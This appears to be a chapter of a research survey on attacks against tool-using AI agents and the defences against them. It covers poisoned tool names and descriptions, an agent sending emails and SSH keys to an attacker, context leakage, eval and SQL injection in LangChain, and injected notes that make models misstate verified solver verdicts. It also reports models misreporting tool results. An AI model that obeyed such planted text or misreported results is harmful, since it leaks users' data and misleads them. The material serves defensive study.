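An outsider who supplies a tool can influence the agent through the tool's name and description, before the agent opens any document. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, studied the simplest use of this position, which is to make the agent choose one's own tool over others that do the same job. Their attacker is an ordinary provider on a tool marketplace who can rewrite a tool's name and description but not its argument schema. The aim is to find the metadata that maximises

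Σ P(the model calls the attacker's tool | all tools' metadata, q)

where the sum runs over users' requests q. The attacker knows the competing tools, has a sample of requests and receives statistics on how often agents choose each tool. A language model proposes new wording, and the attacker keeps the version that agents choose most often over up to ten rounds. Companies test advertisements in much the same way.

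Sneh and colleagues used ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, each with five real tools and 100 requests. Since all five tools suit the task, each should receive about 20 per cent of the calls. For comparison, they added the same few promotional sentences to every target tool's description. As a defence, the agent's model first rewrote all descriptions in neutral language. The table gives the share of calls that went to the attacker's tool.

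| Model | No attack | Fixed promotion | Fixed promotion, neutral rewrite | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, neutral rewrite | ToolTweak adapted to the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1% | 68.6% | 30.2% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8% | 56.1% | 21.3% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 89.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
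| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 38.1% | 20.4% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 61.2% | 32.7% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |

ToolTweak's best result was a rise in selection rate from about 20 to 81.6 per cent, but the fixed promotion did better on five of the six models, so misleading these models about a tool's quality evidently didn't require a search. The search was more useful against neutral rewriting, a defence that removed most of the fixed promotion's effect but much less of ToolTweak's. An attacker who optimised against the rewritten descriptions regained some of the lost effect on every model, and on Llama and Qwen did as well as the original attack had without the defence. ToolTweak's figures are the best of several rounds, so a little of each gain may be luck, which matters most for Llama, where the gain was smallest. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

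If the tools are equally good, an agent's preference for one of them harms the other providers but not the user. However, getting a tool chosen can be an attacker's first step. An agent that picks the attacker's calculator runs the attacker's code and, as later attacks show, may also send it private data.

A malicious tool can also get itself called alongside a legitimate one. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied malicious tools advertised as preparing another tool's input or checking its output. For example, a video search tool expected its input as a list in an unusual format, and agents first called a malicious helper that was advertised as building the list. The researchers tested 66 real tools from the collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. For at least 75 per cent of them, an automatically generated malicious tool could get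 the agent to call it as well. In 72 per cent of those cases, it could also collect the other tool's data. The malicious tool may still do its advertised job correctly, so testing its output wouldn't reveal the attack.

### Descriptions that set another call's arguments

Metadata can affect arguments as well as the choice of tool. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a poisoned description can lead an agent to call a tool with an argument value that the attacker chose.

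An attacker can also use one tool's description to change how an agent calls another tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports an experiment with Cursor, a coding agent that connects to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. The security company connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained false instructions about how to use the email tool, and the adding tool didn't have to run for them to work. Cursor sent the user's emails to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient, and the change appeared only in the arguments of the call.

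The same trick would work on the invoice assistant if its calculator came from an outsider. The calculator's description could affect the account number even if the invoice was clean, the payment service was trustworthy and the sum was correct. A defence that inspects only documents and tool results would miss this. The experiment is from April 2025 and doesn't include a success rate, so it shows that the attack was possible in a widely used product, but not how often it would succeed now.

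A server can present a harmless tool description for approval and replace it later, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull, so inspecting a tool only at installation isn't enough. The company recommends that clients store a fingerprint of the approved description and check it against the current one before each use. This catches later changes, but not a description that was malicious from the start.

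### Correct sums that carry data out

An attacker can also use a tool's arguments to steal data. In a first experiment with Cursor, Invariant Labs gave a tool that adds two numbers a third parameter, for text. The tool's description led the agent to read private files from the user's computer, including a key for logging in to other machines, and to pass their contents in that parameter. The tool still returned the correct sum. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full arguments, so the user couldn't see the key.

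Accuracy and privacy are separate properties here, though the word "robust" tends to combine them. If the invoice assistant used such a calculator, it would report 2,600 every time and pass any accuracy test, while each calculation sent private data to the tool's operator. The calls would also pass the schema check, because the operator's own schema declares the text parameter.

In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents leak their conversations this way. For a leak to happen, the agent must choose the malicious tool and put private context into its arguments, which the tool's code then sends to the attacker. The agent has to supply this context because a tool's code normally can't read the conversation. Jia and colleagues used simulated users to train a language model to write tool names and descriptions that lead agents to choose the tool and pass it private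 context. They then tested the results on requests and conversations not used in training.

They measured the leak by comparing the arguments A with the private text C:

similarity = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Lev is the fewest words or word fragments one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and |A| and |C| are the lengths of the texts. A score of 1 means an exact copy. The similarity figures below cover only cases in which the agent chose the malicious tool.

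| Model running the agent | User's request: tool chosen | User's request: similarity | Chat history: tool chosen | Chat history: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B (used in training the attack) | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.98 | 65% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 0.95 | 67% | 0.91 |

The attack worked on OpenAI's models although its training had used only a small open model. Getting agents to choose the malicious tool was the harder step. Once agents had chosen the tool, they usually copied nearly everything. A test on a commercial product, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern. The agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases and then passed on the stored conversation with a similarity of 0.77. It had 20 tools to choose from, and Jia and colleagues found elsewhere that more rival tools weaken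 the attack, so the lower rate may reflect the longer list as well as a more resistant model.

Scanning tool descriptions before installation hardly helped. Four detectors, including one built for the Model Context Protocol, each missed at least 97 per cent of 200 malicious tools and wrongly flagged at most 2 per cent of legitimate ones.

In the test with users' requests, two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist prompt injection chose the malicious tool in 8 and 10 per cent of cases, against 43 per cent for the original model. Jia and colleagues attribute this improvement mainly to weaker tool use in general. The quality of the arguments did fall, but the models still chose the correct tool in 15 and 17 per cent of ordinary cases, compared with 18 per cent for the original, so worse tool choice can't account for most of the improvement. A bigger problem is that even the original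 model chose the correct tool less than a fifth of the time, which makes it a poor guide to current agents.

A host could also inspect the arguments for private data before each call. Jia and colleagues warn that this would block legitimate calls too, because tools often need details from the conversation. Inspection is harder for an email tool, which needs free text, some of it private, than for a calculator, which needs only numbers. A host could refuse any calculator whose schema has a text parameter, and an attacker could then hide only a little data in a few numbers, not a whole conversation. The host would have to decide for itself what inputs a calculator needs, because the attacker may have written the schema.

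## When can an argument make the tool itself misbehave?

The harm an attacker can cause through a tool's argument depends on the tool's *argument language*, meaning all the arguments the tool accepts and what it does with each. If a calculator runs its argument as Python code, an attacker can delete files by getting a harmful program into the argument, without access to the tool's own code. Accepting only numbers would limit what the attacker can make the calculator do.

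| What the tool accepts | Normal use in the invoice task | Worst accepted argument |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers and an operator | Add 1,240 and 385 | Gives a wrong number or an error, such as division by zero |
| An arithmetic expression | 1240 + 385 + 975 | Can also tie up the machine with a huge calculation |
| A database query | Find the supplier's unpaid invoices | Reads, changes or deletes anything the database account has rights to |
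| A general program | Read the invoice file and add the amounts | Does anything the program's user account can do, such as reading files, sending data or starting other programs |

Each language in the table can express everything in the rows above it, since a query can include a sum and a program can run a query. For two argument languages L₁ and L₂:

if L₁ ⊆ L₂, then the worst harm in L₁ ≤ the worst harm in L₂

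A richer argument language therefore never makes the worst case less severe. This comparison assumes that an attacker can get the model to write any argument the tool accepts. That is pessimistic, but NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* likewise recommends that developers treat a model's output as if anyone who can get text into the model's input controls that output.

### A calculator that ran Python

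LangChain, a framework for building agents, once included a calculator called LLMMathChain. It took a maths question in plain language, had a model write Python code to solve it, and ran the code. An example of its intended use, from NVIDIA's security testers, is finding the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers. Only the prompt restricted the model to mathematics, so a user could get it to output any code they chose, and the interpreter would run it. Several groups, including NVIDIA's, found the flaw independently.

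MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the flaw's official entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists LangChain versions up to 0.0.131 as affected. It classes the flaw as injection, in which one component's output contains elements that the next treats as commands. It rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could exploit it over a network without an account or anyone else's help. The rating reflects possible damage, and an assessment added in 2025 lists no known exploitation.

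LangChain's developers replaced the Python interpreter with NumExpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. In a note on the change, attached to LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*, they reason that a calculator should accept only mathematical expressions. The new version scored the same as the old one on a small set of maths questions.

But NumExpr used Python's "eval" function, which executes text as code, so arguments could still contain more than arithmetic. In September 2023, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) reported that attackers could run arbitrary code through NumExpr in LangChain. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, again rated the vulnerability 9.8. NumExpr's maintainers added a filter in version 2.8.5 that rejects certain symbols and most access to object attributes, explaining that many projects seemed to be using the library on text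 typed by users.

About five weeks after that report, LangChain's developers introduced LLMSymbolicMathChain, an algebra calculator. It passed its input to a different library function that also uses "eval", as OSV's *LangChain Experimental Eval Injection vulnerability* (2026) records. In all three cases, the tool looked like a calculator to its users but accepted arguments written in Python or something close to it.

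### A parser that accepts only arithmetic

A calculator can avoid "eval" altogether by using a parser with three rules:

- An expression is one or more terms, joined by + or −.
- A term is one or more factors, joined by × or ÷.
- A factor is a number, or an expression in brackets.

The parser arranges the text into a tree according to these rules, and a short piece of code does the arithmetic at each branch. The rules don't allow names, so an argument can't refer to a file or a function. If any part of the text breaks the rules, the parser rejects all of it before anything runs. The parser only has to recognise arithmetic, whereas a filter in front of "eval" has to recognise every dangerous expression, including those nobody has thought of yet.

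An attacker could still try to overload the calculator. With these four operations, the number of digits in an exact result grows roughly in proportion to the length of the expression, so limiting the length is enough. If the developer adds powers, a few characters can describe a number with hundreds of millions of digits, so the calculator also needs a limit on time or size.

LangChain's *LLMMathChain* now marks the old calculator as deprecated and suggests a replacement that falls between a filter and a strict parser. The replacement still passes a string to NumExpr, but gives that string access to only two names, pi and e.

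### Requests that become database queries

In ordinary SQL injection, a developer writes a database query with a gap for the user's input, and an attacker enters text that changes the rest of the query. The standard remedy is a *parameterised query*, which sends the query and the value to the database separately, so the database never treats the value as a command. This doesn't help when a model writes the whole query, because there is no fixed part to protect, and a query that deletes a table can still be well formed.

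Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested this on a job-advert website with a LangChain chatbot. The model wrote a query, the database ran it, and the model turned the result into an answer. One version of the chatbot ran a single query per question, and the other could run several. Both had full rights over the database, so the model was the only safeguard. The table gives each attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 over 30 runs and the defences that later stopped it.

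| Attack | Where the attack text came from | One query | Several queries | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Change a record | Chat | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Read a whole table | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Delete a table despite a ban in the prompt | Chat | 100% | 100% | Permissions |
| Read another user's data despite a ban in the prompt | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
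| Falsify the answer another user receives | Stored job advert | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Change another user's email address | Stored job advert | Not possible | 100% | Permissions, guard model |

The first three attacks needed only a plain request, because the model had no instructions to refuse. Bans in the prompt stopped simple attempts but not more elaborate ones. The last two attacks were indirect injections. They took effect when another user's question led the chatbot to read the attacker's advert.

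Thirty nearly identical runs show that an attack is repeatable, but they are weak evidence of how often attackers in general would succeed. Results from other models are more informative. Pedro and colleagues found five models reliable enough for both versions of the chatbot, and repeated the last four attacks on all of them, often after simplifying the wording. The only complete failure was the attempt to change an email address with GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did change the address, but then revealed the attack in their answers or got stuck in a loop. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates don't apply to current ones.

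### Limiting what a query can do

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a copy of an online bookshop with about two million reviews. *Permission hardening* gives the chatbot its own database account, which can read tables but not change them. It adds almost no delay, and the database rejects a deletion whatever wording led the model to request it.

A read-only account can still read other people's data. *Query rewriting* addresses this by replacing each sensitive table with the part that the current user may see. Suppose customer 5 of the invoice service gets the model to write a query for everyone's totals:

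SELECT total FROM invoices

Before the query runs, ordinary code changes it to:

SELECT total FROM (SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = 5) AS permitted

The query now returns only the customer's own totals. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. The rewriting code has to find every reference to a sensitive table, so an error in it could expose data. *Preloading* puts the user's own data in the prompt so the model doesn't have to query the database for it. This works only if the data fits in the prompt, and it makes each request to the model more expensive.

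The remaining defence is a second language model that checks query results for injected text before the chatbot reads them. Each check added about 0.4 seconds. Pedro and colleagues consider this only a partial defence, because an injection can also succeed against the second model.

Yet the guard was the only defence that stopped the falsified answer. Limits on queries couldn't prevent that attack, because the query was harmless and the database correctly returned the stored adverts, one of which contained the attacker's text. Pedro and colleagues tested the defences only on the attacks they had designed them to stop. This hardly matters for permissions, since the database enforces them on every query, but a new attack could still exploit a gap in the rewriting code or evade the guard.

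A developer who wants to limit queries further can write them in advance and let the model supply only a value, such as the supplier's name. A parameterised query then works as intended, and its argument language is almost as narrow as a calculator's. NVIDIA recommends this for all calls to outside services. The model may still supply the wrong name, as with any argument an attacker can influence.

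### Similar flaws since 2023

An argument to a database tool can also make it run code other than SQL. Tenable's *CVE-2024-21513* describes another LangChain component, which ran "eval" on the values the database returned. An attacker who controlled the prompt could therefore run Python code.

In February 2025, the US vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC published an advisory (Cullen, 2025) on PandasAI, a library that lets users ask questions about tables of data in plain language. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-12366 Detail*, prompt injection could make the library run arbitrary Python code. The vendor responded by adding adjustable security settings and a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. NVIDIA, whose testers reported the flaw, concluded that filtering the code helps but isn't enough to make it safe to run. In a separate review of dozens of applications,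 NVIDIA still ranks running model-written code without enough isolation among the most serious recurring problems.

Other parts of an application can also treat a model's output as a program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe eight types of attack in which an attacker influences a conventional web component through a model. They draw five from earlier reports and construct three by analogy. In one documented case, an application passed the model's reply to a template engine, software that fills in web pages and runs any code marked as such in a template. An attacker could therefore run commands on the server. The paper argues that the model usually gives attackers a new way to reach such a flaw rather than creating it.

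Even an argument with a simple format can be dangerous if it names something powerful. A web address is short, but a tool that fetches any address can reach internal services that the attacker can't contact directly. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this on a purpose-built ticket application with seven models and five attack scenarios. The attack's success rate on this same application varied substantially between models. A more resistant model therefore reduces the risk, but a developer who later changes models may lose that protection without changing the tool.

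### Sandboxes and least privilege

Some tools need a rich argument language. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39659* (2023) lists as a vulnerability that a crafted script could run arbitrary code through LangChain's Python tool, but running Python is what the tool is for. In such cases a developer can restrict the environment instead:

possible effects = effects the argument can express ∩ effects the environment allows

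The sign ∩ means "both at once". An arithmetic parser narrows the first set, and a read-only database account narrows the second. *Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. To total the invoice, a Python program needs to read one file and return a number. If a sandbox allows only this and limits running time, a hostile program can do little more than return a wrong total.

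Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, explain why a single sandbox for everything rarely works well. A container keeps both harmful and useful changes off the user's machine. Cutting off the network would stop an agent from leaking a key, but also from publishing a project at the user's request. In one observed case, an agent running on Claude 4.5 Haiku copied a configuration file containing a secret key into a project and then published the project. The user had asked for both steps, so no fixed set of permissions could have allowed them and prevented the leak.

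Adam and colleagues therefore propose a small sandbox around each action, such as writing a file, with permissions that depend on the user's request. A program first analyses the tool's code to list everything the tool might do and check that the sandboxes are in place. This analysis can show that a tool writes files, but often not which files, because the path is supplied only when the tool is called. The sandbox checks the path at that point and can allow a write to the project folder while blocking one to the system's settings. A prototype tested on an existing tool server found actions that lacked a sandbox. The method depends on developers adding the sandboxes to their tools and on someone supplying the right policy for each request.

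### What a narrow tool gains and loses

Parsers, parameterised queries, sandboxes and least privilege are established software defences, and they give the best support so far for the claim by Qin and colleagues that tools resist attacks on wording. Developers can also verify a narrow tool in a way that is impossible for a neural model. For example, they can prove, rule by rule, that no expression the arithmetic parser accepts can affect the outside world. A number has no such effect, and neither does adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two expressions that have none. The proof covers expressions of any length, provided the code follows the rules. Pedro and colleagues know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input.

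These guarantees make the tools less flexible. NumExpr's security filter at first rejected numbers in scientific notation and broke pandas, a widely used data library. The next version, NumExpr 2.8.6, fixed this and let users switch the filter off, but doing so restores the old behaviour and its risk. A read-only chatbot can't update a customer's phone number, and a set of prepared queries can answer only the questions its developer expected.

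A narrow tool can also move work back to the model, so that more of the answer depends on the neural network. On the Fibonacci question, a model with Python can write a short loop and have the interpreter compute the numbers. An arithmetic parser can't run an attacker's program, but the model has to list the six numbers itself before the parser can add them.

Developers can recover some flexibility by offering several narrow tools. NVIDIA's review recommends mapping the model's output to a fixed set of permitted functions, and using an isolated sandbox if an application must run generated code. The invoice assistant needs only a few functions, such as adding amounts and looking up a supplier. An analyst exploring years of invoices can't list every question in advance, so a general query tool with a read-only account is a better fit.

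## Can the answer be changed after the tool has computed it?

A strict parser can ensure that the calculator only does arithmetic. But after the calculator returns 2,600, the model still has to report that result to the user with the supplier's text in its context.

Models make mistakes at this stage even when nobody attacks them. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of these errors, sorted into four kinds. In the invoice task, the model might report 2,060 instead of 2,600, add that the total includes tax when the calculator returned nothing about tax, leave out a figure the user asked for, or offer to book a courier when it has no tool for that. Ivanov and colleagues describe these errors as widespread, but they created many of their examples by editing correct ones, so the dataset doesn't show how often each kind occurs in practice.

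A model can also credit a tool with a check that the tool never made. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a tool for verifying evidence and reported that the timestamps were "in full alignment", although the tool doesn't assess whether events are physically plausible. An assistant would make the same mistake if it told the user that a calculator had confirmed an invoice when it had only confirmed a sum.

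### Reversing a verified verdict

An attacker can cause narration errors on purpose. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this with a SAT solver, a deterministic program that decides whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Their worked example is

(x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If x is true, the second part fails. If y is true, the third part fails, and if both are false, the first part fails. No choice works, so the solver returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable. Anyone can confirm this by trying all four combinations, without trusting the solver.

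Each formula in the experiment described a way a system could violate a property. If the formula was satisfiable, a counterexample existed and the property failed; otherwise, the property held. The formulas had 8 or 10 variables, so ordinary code could check every verdict independently, if necessary by trying all combinations of values (up to 1,024). The model then received the question, the formula, the verified verdict and the rule for interpreting it. It had to explain the result, then restate the verdict on one line and say whether the property held on another. Without injected text, the models got only 4 of 240 conclusions wrong, and Llama made all four errors.

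The attacker could add text inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict, but couldn't change the verdict, the check or the system's instructions. This could happen in practice if the formula came from an outside document. Huang and Deng used four fixed kinds of text and later added two adaptive kinds, written to counter a warning in the model's instructions. The table gives the share of trials in which the model reported the opposite of the right conclusion.

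| Injected text | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Open instruction, inside the formula | 70% | 7% |
| False correction of the result, inside the formula | 47% | 14% |
| Open instruction, in a note | 57% | 17% |
| Claim that colleagues have confirmed the opposite, in a note | 71% | 18% |
| **All four fixed kinds** | **61%** | **14%** |
| Adaptive: claim that the warning doesn't apply to this note | 64% | 43% |
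| Adaptive: note posing as the author of the instructions | 75% | 22% |

Without a warning, the four fixed texts reversed the conclusion in 295 of 480 trials. In 57 per cent of these failures, the model restated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. For the worked formula, such an answer would say that the solver found the formula unsatisfiable and then tell the user that it is satisfiable. Huang and Deng call this a *stealthy* failure, because a program that checks only the restated verdict would not detect it. In the other 43 per cent, which they call *compliant* failures, the model also misreported the verdict.

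The models varied widely. The last column shows how often each model contradicted the verified verdict in a separate test, after the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and suggested the opposite answer.

| Model | Injected text, no warning | Injected text, with warning | User suggests the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% | 62% |
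| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% | timed out |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% | 23% |

gpt-oss never gave in to a mistaken user, yet it was the most vulnerable to planted text, so resistance to one kind of pressure doesn't guarantee resistance to another. DeepSeek-R1 timed out in the last test because it tried to solve the formula itself instead of reporting the verdict. Results also depended heavily on the kind of injected text. Qwen ignored the open instruction in a note in all 24 trials, but the note about colleagues misled it in 58 per cent. A developer who tried only the first would have thought the model safe.

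Huang and Deng argue that the models weren't simply obeying commands, because the note about colleagues contains no command and was still among the most effective. The evidence is weak, because that note does include a polite request about how to phrase the summary, and the two open instructions together did slightly better than the two subtler texts, at 64 against 59 per cent. But a filter that looks only for commands could miss the false correction, which worked in almost half of the trials.

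### What a warning achieves

The warning told the model that the formula and any notes were untrusted and that nothing in them could override the verified verdict. It cut the reversal rate from 61 to 14 per cent. Stealthy failures fell from about 168 to 36 and compliant ones from about 127 to 32, a drop of roughly three quarters each. The stealthy share of the remaining failures was nearly the same as before, at 53 per cent. Huang and Deng write that the warning mostly removed the compliant failures and barely helped with the stealthy ones, but their own counts don't support this.

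An attacker who knows about the warning can undo much of its effect. The more effective adaptive note, which included a claim that the warning didn't apply to it, reversed the conclusion in 43 per cent of trials, compared with 64 per cent without a warning. The warning therefore prevented only about a third of the reversals.

Asking a model to cross-check its sources can also help. *Towards Reliable Agentic LLMs* (Wang, 2025) reports that when models were prompted to compare reference texts before answering, the highest attack success rate on one set of questions fell by an average of 30 percentage points. The model in the solver experiment has less to compare, since it receives one verdict and one text that contradicts it.

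Huang and Deng tested only small open models, leaving out frontier models partly because they considered the output too variable. Their attacks were short, single-turn templates, and every answer was yes or no. They also assumed that the formula correctly expressed the user's question. The 480 trials reused the same few formulas, so they are weaker evidence than 480 separate problems would be. The experiment shows that an attacker can reverse a verified answer, but the 61 per cent may not hold for larger models or other attacks.

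### Letting code state the answer

Huang and Deng also prove when a system can rule out reversals. Let v be the verified verdict and ρ(v) the answer that follows from it. For the worked formula, v is "unsat" and ρ(v) is "the formula is unsatisfiable". Their first theorem compares three programs that could monitor the model's answer:

| Model's answer | Compare restated verdict with v | Compare conclusion with restated verdict | Compare conclusion with ρ(v) |
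|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsat", so unsatisfiable (faithful) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Unsat", but satisfiable (stealthy) | **Accepts** | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Sat", so satisfiable (compliant) | Rejects | **Accepts** | Rejects |

The entries in bold are missed reversals. Only the last program, which compares the conclusion with ρ(v), catches both kinds. Running the other two together would also catch both, since an answer that passes both programs must have the right conclusion.

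The second theorem follows from how the last program works. To check the model's conclusion, the program must first compute ρ(v), which is the right answer. If code can derive the answer from the verdict, it can output that answer directly, whatever the model wrote, and the reversal rate is then zero. This requires no assumption about the model or the attacker's skill, but it does require a correct formula and a sound check of the verdict. If the model had included the 410 units from last year's order in the sum, the code would have displayed the wrong total, 3,010.

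For the invoice, a simple rule can insert the calculator's result into the sentence "The total is …". *Logic-LM* already used such fixed rules for its simplest results. The rule works only if the user doesn't also see a contrary claim from the model. If code displays 2,600 and the model adds below it that the correct total is 3,010, the user has to decide which to believe. The host could leave out the model's text or restrict it to a separate comment field.

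No such rule exists for a question like "Should I pay this invoice?", because the answer depends on more than the total, so neither a perfect monitor nor direct output is possible. Huang and Deng show that no defence on the output is then guaranteed to work against an attacker who fully controls the narration, but they overstate this result when they conclude that no such defence can hold the reversal rate below one. Real attackers have less control, and the injected texts in the experiment failed in 39 per cent of trials even without a defence. A developer can also narrow the problem by having code output the total and leaving only the recommendation to the model.

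### Would the model have caught a faulty tool?

Displaying the tool's output directly also passes on the tool's errors. If an intruder has altered the calculator so that it adds 100 to every total, the code will display 2,700 when the correct total is 2,600. A model that reads the result might notice the error, so leaving the model out of this step could remove a useful check.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a broken calculator that changed a digit, the size or the sign of the right answer. The models tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong, with a request to verify its output, raised its accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent.

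More recent models still accept many faulty results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a tool for running code, then altered every number the tool returned. They multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and also reversed its sign in half of the problems. On average, the models passed on the wrong number in 35.5 per cent of cases. When the factor was between about 2 and 101, the average was 24.5 per cent.

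The next table shows how often seven of the models adopted the smaller errors on problems that they had solved without a tool.

| Model | Accuracy without a tool | Wrong result adopted on problems it could solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.1% | 17.0% |
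| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 7.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 93.0% | 4.7% |

The seven models were similarly good at arithmetic, so skill can't explain the differences. Some evidently check a tool's result against their own estimate far more often than others. Direct output would remove a fairly effective check for Muse Glimmer or Gemini, but GPT-5.4-nano would have passed on most of the errors anyway.

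Six models also adopted the wrong number 40.2 per cent of the time when it came from a tool call, but 1.8 per cent of the time when the user supplied the same output. Yang and colleagues point out that the two conditions also differed in which tools the models could use, so trust in tools may not explain the whole gap.

Models sometimes recognise an error and pass it on anyway. When the two thinking versions of Qwen3 adopted a wrong result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of cases and contained the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Yet across all the models, only 4.2 per cent of final answers that adopted false content from code or web search included a warning to the user. Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of wrong code results from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent and hardly affected accuracy when the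 results were correct.

But calling the same tool again doesn't help if the fault is permanent. A deterministic calculator that adds 100 will return 2,700 every time, and the repeated result may look like confirmation. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) found that false results lowered the share of tasks completed by data-analysis agents by 26 to 39 percentage points. Retrying helped when only one result was false, but when the tool kept returning false results, agents adopted wrong answers even after checking. A useful second check has to come from a different source, such as another calculator or the model's own rough estimate.

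Yang and colleagues tested four frontier models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on web search alone. They replaced the right answer in the search results with a plausible wrong one, such as the name of a former German chancellor. All four models adopted the false answer about half of the time, and they did so in 33 to 40 per cent of cases where they had answered correctly without searching. False text can thus make frontier models give up a correct answer. But the study didn't test injected text against a verified result, so it can't show how often Huang and Deng's attack would succeed on these models.

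### Overruling a correct tool

Models can also reject a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained to solve maths problems with a code tool. One problem asked for the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code returned 17, which is correct because the minimum is at x² = 16, where the squared distance is 16 + (8 − 9)² = 17. The model's own reasoning had produced 18, the squared distance where the curve crosses the horizontal axis, and the model answered 18.

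Xu and colleagues call this "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15 per cent of the wrong answers for each of the four models on each of four sets of problems. Because this is a share of errors rather than of all answers, it makes distrust seem more common than it is. Even if a model rejects very few correct results, those rejections will be concentrated among its wrong answers. The finding is therefore compatible with the over-reliance that Yang and colleagues measured.

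To reduce such errors, Xu and colleagues estimate how confident the model was in the code it wrote. For a piece of code with n tokens, the score is

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the highest probability the model gave to any token at that position. If C is above a threshold, the system tells the model to accept the result. Otherwise it tells the model to reconsider its reasoning and code. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. It may do little against an attacker, though. A model can be confident in a well-written sum that includes the 410 units, and a high score reveals nothing about a calculator whose code someone has altered.

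A model should accept correct results and reject false ones, but it is hard to improve one ability without harming the other. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately with 542 factual questions. Four small instruction-tuned models followed a correct tool in 86 to 93 per cent of cases where their own answer had been wrong, but kept their own correct answer in only 6.5 to 17.1 per cent of cases where the tool was wrong.

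After training on examples of both situations, Mistral 7B kept its correct answers in 53.4 per cent of cases, up from 10.9, but followed correct tools in only 57.9 per cent, down from 86.0. With the same training, Llama 3.1 8B kept its correct answers in 31.6 per cent of cases, up from 17.1, and still followed correct tools almost as often as before. However, when the tool returned only an error message, Llama declined to answer in 70 per cent of cases, down from 84 per cent before the training.

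## How often do prompt injections succeed against agents with tools?

Tests of prompt injection run the agent through a whole task and check what it did with its tools, because an error such as a wrong total does little harm until someone acts on it. An agent with access to a payment service can act on it within seconds.

### How a test case is built

A test case has four parts: a task from an innocent user, a place where the attacker can insert text, an action the attacker wants, and a check for whether the agent took it. In a test of the invoice assistant, the user might ask it to pay an invoice whose notes field contains the attacker's text. The attacker wants the assistant to transfer money to another account, and after the run a program searches the simulated bank's records for that transfer.

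Two early benchmarks for prompt injection against agents with tools, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, date from 2024. InjecAgent sorts attacks by type of harm, and AgentDojo contains 629 test cases. In AgentDojo's first results, attacks on weak models often failed only because the models couldn't carry them out.

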